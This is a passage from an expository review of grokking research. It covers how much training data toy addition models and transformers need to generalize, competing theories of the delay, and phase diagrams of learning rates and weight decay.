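whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of the matrix of dot products $\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$ divided by $Z_0$. They are $(5 \pm \sqrt5)/Z_0$, so $\lambda_3 = (5-\sqrt5)/Z_0 \approx 2.76/Z_0$. Adding (1,3) and (2,2) raises it to $4/Z_0$.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. The four pairs (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2) also determine the line, but their $\lambda_3$ is only $2/Z_0$.

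| Training pairs | $\lambda_3$ | RQI of an ideal model | Pairs it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), (1,1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2 of 10 |
| (0,2), (1,1), (0,3), (1,2) | 2.76/$Z_0$ | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| (0,2), (1,1), (0,3), (1,2), (1,3), (2,2) | 4/$Z_0$ | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Every pair except (2,2) | 2.76/$Z_0$ | 1 | 10 of 10 |

With four training pairs, the embeddings form a perfect line, but the network can't answer any new sum. The training set covers only the sums 2 and 3, and it already contains every pair that has them. The embeddings place the input for 2 + 3 correctly, but the training set has no label for it. The labels have no order, so the decoder can't extrapolate from 2 and 3 to 5. Liu and colleagues write that a unique linear structure "would result in perfect generalization", but that isn't always true, as this example shows.

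The paper's example for $p = 6$ shows the same thing. It lists eight training samples that determine the line, but (2,4) appears twice, so only seven are distinct. Of the 14 remaining pairs, a network whose embeddings lie on this line could answer only 2 + 2.

The paper's definitions also yield a minimum for perfect accuracy, which the paper does not calculate. If $n$ training pairs share a sum, they supply at most $n-1$ independent equations, so a training set covering $s$ different sums supplies at most $|D| - s$. Fixing the line takes $p-2$ equations. Answering everything also requires at least one example of each of the $2p-1$ sums. Together,

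$$|D| \geq (2p-1) + (p-2) = 3p-3.$$

A training set can reach this minimum if it contains $(k-1,k+1)$ and $(k,k)$ for each number $k$ between the two ends, plus one pair for every sum still missing. For $p = 10$ the minimum is 27 of 55 pairs, or 49%, which is more than the paper's threshold of 22 pairs. Far fewer pairs can be enough to determine the line alone. The ten pairs with sum 8 or 9 do so, but they do not let the network answer any other pair.

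A random training set generally needs more pairs than the minimum. For $p = 10$, four sums have only one pair each: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9. A network can't infer their answers from other pairs, and a random set of 22 includes all four only about 2% of the time. Even if its embeddings formed a perfect line, a network trained on 22 random pairs could answer only about 22 of the other 33 on average. The transition near a training fraction of 0.4 therefore marks the point where the structure becomes determined, and accuracy should keep improving well beyond it.

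### Other accounts of the threshold

Missing answers matter less in modular addition, where many pairs give the same remainder. Most other work on the critical amount of data is about this task and often measures something different.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that a network contains competing circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Weight decay favors efficient circuits, meaning those that produce confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while a generalizing circuit does not lose efficiency. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient.

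They tested this on transformers learning addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, did need larger weights to reach the same confidence when given more data. They also used the theory to predict "ungrokking". To test this, they trained networks on all the pairs until the networks generalized, then continued training on a small subset. Test accuracy collapsed when the subset was below a certain size, and changing the strength of weight decay did not change that size.

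Ungrokking is good evidence that this threshold differs from the one Liu and colleagues calculated. A network whose embeddings already form a line satisfies the equations from any subset of the data. Its effective loss is zero, so removing examples would not move the embeddings.

Varma and colleagues also object that a theory of determined structure does not explain semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only middling accuracy. They saw this clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs. The toy model can reach middling accuracy if its training set omits some sums, but that explanation is implausible for their runs, which used at least 1,500 examples for 113 possible answers.

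In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) studies how much data a network needs for training to be able to reach a generalizing solution. He describes the features that a two-layer network learns as peaks of an energy function. When the training data include every pair for addition modulo $M$, each peak is a wave of a single frequency, the kind of feature that places numbers on a circle. Tian proved that these peaks survive with high probability when the network trains on a random sample whose size is on the order of $M\log M$ pairs. That sample is a smaller share of all $M^2$ pairs as $M$ grows, and his experiments followed the predicted curve.

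The three thresholds are therefore different quantities. Liu and colleagues calculate how much data is needed to determine a structure, Varma and colleagues how much is needed for weight decay to favor it, and Tian how much is needed for it to remain a stable endpoint of training. Near Tian's boundary, memorizing and generalizing peaks can coexist, so the amount of data alone does not determine the outcome. With 20% of the pairs for $M = 127$, networks generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005.

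The scaling is more similar than the definitions are. The minimum of $3p-3$ grows linearly with $p$, and random sampling adds a logarithmic factor in the toy model too. This is because a number that appears in no training pair has an unconstrained embedding, and including every number takes on the order of $p\log p$ random pairs.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with sine activations. Any such network of fixed width that fits its training data will generalize once it has roughly $p$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that learners that treat the labels as interchangeable, including common training methods with a random last layer, need at least on the order of $p$ examples. This requirement resembles the toy model's, since such a learner cannot distinguish two labels it has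 never seen. Ootani likewise found that the data threshold rises with the number of possible answers. *GenEFT* (2024) estimates the required data from the number of bits needed to specify the structure.

The amount of data a network needs may also change during training. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the early period, when a network's features barely change and it behaves like a simpler method with fixed features. They proved that such a method, if it treats the numbers symmetrically, needs a constant fraction of all pairs to generalize, however large $p$ is. Once the features change, a network whose weights stay small can generalize from roughly $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ pairs. If the amount of data falls between these two requirements, a network would fit its examples early and could generalize only later.

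This makes experimental thresholds hard to interpret, because they depend on when the researchers stop training. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the threshold for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of the pairs and describe generalization below it as impossible. Their transformers failed to generalize from 20% of the pairs even after 30,000 iterations. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), 16 networks were trained on 25% of the pairs for modulus 113. All of them memorized the training pairs, but none generalized within the allotted training.

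But Varma and colleagues did 200 runs using only 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 ordered pairs, or 12 to 16%. Many of these runs eventually generalized perfectly, some after millions of passes through the data at middling accuracy. The 25% figure therefore reflects training time as well as the amount of data.

Singh and colleagues got networks to generalize from 20% of the pairs by also training them on the outputs of a network that had learned a different modulus. Those outputs carry extra information, so the result doesn't show that the labels alone would have been enough. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider transformers needed fewer examples, and counting equations among embeddings cannot explain this effect of model size.

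### What sets the time

The effective theory uses the grokking rate to estimate how long the embeddings take to form a line. The rate does not predict the delay that defines grokking, because that delay also depends on how soon the decoder fits the training data, and the effective loss leaves out the decoder. The theory has no memorization stage, and its springs pull on the embeddings from the first step.

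It also leaves out weight decay. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data exactly, and that the small remaining error keeps reshaping the features after training accuracy has peaked. They predict that the time to generalize is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda_W)$, where $\lambda_W$ is the strength of weight decay. The prediction held for small networks learning modular addition across a grid of 84 by 90 settings, and for a transformer on a smaller grid. Other researchers have derived the same scaling for linear models, so Pracher and colleagues caution that the timing alone does not show that features changed.

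Both theories make the time inversely proportional to the learning rate. The other factor is $\lambda_3$, which depends on the training examples, in one theory and weight decay in the second. The main experiments applied no weight decay to the toy model's embeddings, so they could not show how it affects them. The $1/\lambda_3$ prediction also hasn't settled why larger networks take longer to grok when they have less training data. In 2023, a year after Liu and colleagues proposed it, Varma and colleagues still listed the steep rise in grokking time on small training sets as unexplained.

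## Phase diagrams of prompt, late and failed generalization

The effective loss cannot predict the delay that defines grokking, so Liu and colleagues studied the delay by experiment. They trained many networks under different settings and plotted the outcomes as phase diagrams, which in physics show the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

### Four outcomes

Each run belongs to one of four phases, depending on whether and when its accuracy passes 90%.

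| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

Comprehension and grokking together form the Goldilocks zone, the settings under which a network generalizes. The diagrams vary training settings, such as learning rates, but not the size of the training set. In the toy model, the training set stayed fixed at 45 of the 55 pairs for addition and 24 of the 36 for the permutation group $S_3$, well above the critical training fractions of about 0.4 and 0.5.

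The borders between phases depend on the chosen thresholds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires a gap of only 500 epochs for grokking, and an epoch equals a step in its experiments, so a run with a gap of 700 steps could count as grokking there but as comprehension here. Under the limit of 100,000 steps, Power and colleagues' best-known run would count as memorization because it generalized only near step one million. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] “Towards Understanding Grokking”*, proposed smooth phase diagrams while trying to reproduce the results.

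The addition runs had only ten validation pairs, so a network must answer all ten correctly to exceed 90%. Four of the possible pairs, such as 0 + 0, have a sum that no other pair shares. A random split puts at least one of these four in the validation set about 56% of the time, and then no choice of settings can get the network past 90%. Since the published diagrams include comprehension, Liu and colleagues must have used a split that avoids this or counted exactly 90% as sufficient.

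### Embeddings against decoder

Liu and colleagues trained the embeddings and the decoder with separate optimizers and learning rates. In one sweep on the regression version of addition, they varied both rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorization. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalized only after a long time, because the decoder was slow to learn the answers. The best results came when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

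The proposed explanation is that two ways of lowering the training loss compete. A fast decoder can memorize each training pair separately before the embeddings have moved far. The training loss is then close to zero, so little signal remains to pull pairs with the same answer together. With a slower decoder, errors last longer, and the embeddings can reduce them by bringing those pairs together.

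Liu and colleagues made three more diagrams, for addition as regression, addition as classification, and $S_3$. In each, they fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. All four phases appeared in every diagram. High decoder learning rates led to memorization when weight decay was low and to confusion when it was high.

Weight decay may explain why confusion appears at high learning rates. At every step, the optimizer multiplies each decoder weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. With $\lambda = 10$, this shrinks each weight by 10% per step at a learning rate of 0.01, but by only 0.1% at 0.0001. At the higher rate, the decoder must constantly rebuild what it has learned, and it probably stays too simple to distinguish the answers.

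Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization in all three diagrams. A faster or more capable decoder fits the training set sooner, after which the embeddings move more slowly, so the structure forms later. Liu and colleagues infer that grokking is an undesirable phase caused by poorly tuned settings.

But the order of the phases follows partly from their definitions. If the delay grows smoothly from one setting to the next, it must pass 1,000 steps before it becomes too long for the 100,000-step limit. Some runs in the memorization region may have needed more time.

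Three further sweeps on addition varied the decoder's learning rate together with another setting:

- **Batch size**, the number of examples per training step. At low decoder learning rates, small batches led to grokking, while using all 45 examples at once led to comprehension. Liu and colleagues compare the noise of small batches to shaking a crystal while it forms.
- **Initialization scale**, the spread of the embeddings at the start. A smaller spread favored comprehension. The paper's explanation is that nearby particles interact more readily. They also have less distance to cover.
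- **Weight decay on the embeddings.** This had little effect.

### A transformer and handwritten digits

The transformer that formed a circle for addition modulo 53 grokked when its embeddings and decoder had the same optimizer settings. Liu and colleagues then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001, without weight decay, and varied the decoder's settings. Some weight decay on the decoder made generalization much faster, whereas the toy model did not need any. They suggest, but did not test, that the number of embedding dimensions explains the difference. Each number's embedding has 256 dimensions in the transformer and one in the toy model, so the transformer's decoder has many more ways to separate the training pairs, and weight decay discourages the complicated ones.

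Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step, had an even clearer effect. With a high dropout rate in the decoder, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared. Like weight decay, dropout makes memorization harder, so this result supports the view that a decoder with too much freedom causes the delay. It does not show that the delay depends on the relative speed of the embeddings.

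Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. This required an unusual setup, with only 1,000 training images and initial weights several times larger than normal. They also lowered the validation threshold for comprehension and grokking to 60%. Treating the last layer as the decoder, they varied its learning rate and the network's weight decay. High values of both led to confusion. As the values fell, comprehension, grokking and memorization appeared in that order.

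On MNIST, the phases appear in a similar order to those in the toy model, but the learning rate has the opposite effect. Memorization occurs in the toy model when the decoder learns quickly, whereas on MNIST it occurred when the last layer learned slowly and weight decay was low. An explanation based on whether the embeddings or the decoder learn faster does not predict the MNIST result.

*Two Speeds of Learning* later cast further doubt on the MNIST example. It examined a run with the same recipe that reached only about 80% test accuracy by the end. Before the late improvement, the network's internal representation of the images had been getting worse, as measured by the accuracy of a newly fitted linear classifier in identifying the digits from it. Both the decline and the delay disappeared with normal initial weights and the full training set. The late rise in accuracy therefore seems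 to come from an unfavorable recipe and a poorly fitted last layer, so it is weak evidence that MNIST networks learn structure late.

### Graph relations and two particles

In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) tested the Goldilocks zone on a different kind of task. A network had to predict whether a relation holds for each of the 900 ordered pairs of 30 elements. The four relations were equality modulo 3, equality modulo 5, "greater than", and a complete bipartite graph, in which two elements are related if they belong to different groups. The decoder received the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum, so nothing in the design favored parallelograms. A good arrangement for equality modulo 3, for example, is three clusters.

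Models with different numbers of decoder layers were trained on 60% of the pairs. Test accuracy was highest at intermediate depths for all four relations, though the best range for "greater than" was slightly different. The proposed explanation is that a decoder that is too simple cannot decode even a good arrangement of embeddings, while one that is too complex can decode any arrangement, including a random one, so the embeddings get no useful training signal in either case. This extends the Goldilocks zone from training settings to decoder size.

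Baek and his coauthors also built a small mathematical model of the competition. It follows two embeddings that should produce the same answer. Let $c$ be half the signed distance between them, and let $a$ be the decoder's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its output changes along the line that joins them. In one dimension, with a linear decoder, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2\eta_A c^2 a, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -\eta_x a^2 c,$$

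where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_x$ are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. The two outputs differ by an amount proportional to $ac$. Training can remove the difference by bringing the embeddings together, so that $c$ goes to zero, or by making the decoder ignore the distance between them, so that $a$ goes to zero. The model treats the first outcome as generalization and the second as memorization.

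The quantity

$$C = \frac{a^2}{2\eta_A} - \frac{c^2}{\eta_x}$$

decides which of these happens. Its two terms change at the same rate, $-2a^2c^2$, so $C$ stays constant throughout training. If $C$ is positive, $a$ cannot reach zero, and the embeddings must meet. If $C$ is negative, $c$ cannot reach zero, and they stay apart. When the initial values of $a$ and $c$ come from normal distributions with widths $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$, the probability that the embeddings meet is

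$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_c}\sqrt{\frac{\eta_x}{2\eta_A}}\right).$$

With equal widths, this probability is about 39% when the learning rates are equal, 73% when the embeddings learn ten times faster than the decoder, and 14% when the decoder learns ten times faster than the embeddings. A smaller $\sigma_c$ raises the probability, which agrees with the finding that embeddings generalize more easily when they start close together.

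The experiments were meant to confirm the model, but as the paper's text describes them, they contradict it. The probability in this formula depends on the ratio $\eta_x/\eta_A$, so the border between generalization and memorization should have a slope of +1 on a plot with logarithmic axes. The text predicts a slope of −1, reports observing it, and gives the rule of thumb that generalization requires the product of the two learning rates to be below about $10^{-7}$. Raising the embeddings' learning rate therefore helps generalization under the formula but hurts it under the product rule. The caption to the diagrams mentions a "slope-1 boundary", which could mean either +1 or −1.

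In a further set of diagrams, the decoder's weight decay did not move the border between memorization and generalization. This agrees with the formula, which does not include weight decay, but in most other work on grokking weight decay has a strong effect.

### Weight size as the cause of the delay

Three of the original authors soon proposed another cause. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023), in *Omnigrok*, focused on the weight norm $w$, the overall size of a network's weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training set easily, but good generalization tends to occur near some smaller norm $w_c$. A network that starts above $w_c$ first finds a nearby solution that memorizes. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ then shrinks the weights roughly as $w(t) = w_0e^{-\gamma t}$, so the network reaches $w_c$ after

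$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Their experiments support this account. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude. When they initialized the weights at 0.8 times the usual size and held the norm fixed, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The second result is stronger evidence because the experiment directly controlled the weight norm, the proposed cause of the delay, and the delay nearly disappeared.

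In this account, the decoder has to learn on the order of $p^2$ separate cases when the embeddings are placed randomly, but only about $p$ when they lie on a line. Random embeddings therefore require larger weights, and a weight norm that suits them is too large for embeddings on a line. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark use this difference to explain why grokking is so dramatic in arithmetic and usually absent from image classification, where a network can do fairly well without learning a new representation.

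The two accounts differ more sharply on the decoder's learning rate, $\eta_D$. In the competition account, a fast decoder promotes memorization. In *Omnigrok*'s analysis of the addition model, a fast decoder shortens the delay, which is proportional to $1/(\eta_D\gamma)$. Both effects could occur at different stages, since a fast decoder may memorize sooner and, with weight decay, also lose the memorized solution sooner. This would also explain the order of the phases on MNIST.

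Other evidence on the weight norm is mixed. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared five networks of the same width that differed in architecture, activation function or weight decay. When the networks generalized, their typical weight size was between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This suggests a common threshold, but Manir and Rupa ran each configuration only once. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, found grokking outside the range of norms that *Omnigrok* would predict.

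### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute grokking to a change from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, a network fits the data by recombining its initial internal features, which barely change, whereas in rich training the features reorganize. Kumar and colleagues could induce or remove grokking by scaling the network's output, which controls how quickly features change. This account generalizes the competition between embeddings and decoder. In the toy model, lazy training would mean the decoder fits the answers while the embeddings barely change.

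In the strictest version of this account, features stay fixed until test accuracy starts to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* tested this on modular addition, permutations and a parity task by measuring how easily a network's representation separates the different answers. Between about 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this separation on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise. Meanwhile, the last layer adapted mainly to the training examples. This bias toward the training examples was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

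This study is the best recent support for the idea that two parts of a network learn at different speeds. It does not exactly confirm the toy model's version, because it divides the network in a different place. It separates the final linear layer from everything before it, so its slow part includes most of what Liu and colleagues call the decoder.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the speed of feature learning matters. It examines the effective learning rate, roughly the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. Raising this rate again could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that did so also made the features change faster. This suggests a link to the weight-norm account, since shrinking the weights also raises the effective learning rate.

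### How much tuning can do

Several studies confirm that training settings can decide whether and when a model generalizes. Xu and colleagues proved that tuning can strengthen or eliminate grokking in ridge regression, which has no embeddings to compete with a decoder. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), nearly all configurations grokked when weight decay was at least 1.0, whatever the learning rate. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did, and the learning rate mattered. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two tasks took about 98,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 0.1 and never did without weight decay. But the toy model and Hwang and Park's run show that weight decay is not always necessary.

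Pracher and colleagues mapped the phases for addition modulo 23 on their grid of learning rates and weight decays. Networks memorized when both were low, and the product of the two was constant along the border between memorization and grokking. In their theory, this border exists because training was limited to 24,000 steps, and below the border useful features grow too slowly to finish in that time. Very strong weight decay prevented the networks from fitting the training set, much like confusion in the toy model. But each network used one learning rate for all its weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether embeddings need to learn faster than the decoder.

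Manir and Rupa's results show that tuning a single setting can shorten the delay without producing comprehension. They trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. For a network that sums its two embeddings, as the toy model does, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, almost in inverse proportion. At 0.002, the network failed to fit the training set. The shortest average delay for a transformer in the same sweep was 24,000 steps. Neither network came near the 1,000-step limit for comprehension, though Manir and Rupa note that networks trained on more of the data generalize without the characteristic delay.

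They also found that careful tuning did not remove the difference between architectures. In their abstract, they reported that the transformer's delay was 1.11 times that of the simpler network. They corrected this figure to 1.90 after choosing the best weight decay for each architecture, although the transformer's delays varied widely between runs.

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue that data and architecture matter more than training settings. They repeated the sweep over learning rate and weight decay on an exponentiation task, using seven input ranges. As the range and the number of examples grew, memorization became rarer and then disappeared, while comprehension became more common. None of these diagrams showed grokking, so they are better evidence about memorization than about delayed generalization.

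In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues changed only which examples the network saw. They first trained a transformer on a random half of the ordered pairs for addition modulo 97, and it grokked as usual. They then kept $a+b$ and $b+a$ together, either both in the training set or both in the validation set. With the same number of examples and the same settings, the network did not generalize in any of ten runs. It had fewer distinct facts to learn from, because a random half of the ordered pairs includes about 75% of all combinations in at least one order, while the symmetric split includes only about 50%. Tian and colleagues did not retune the settings for the new split, so other settings might have let the network generalize.
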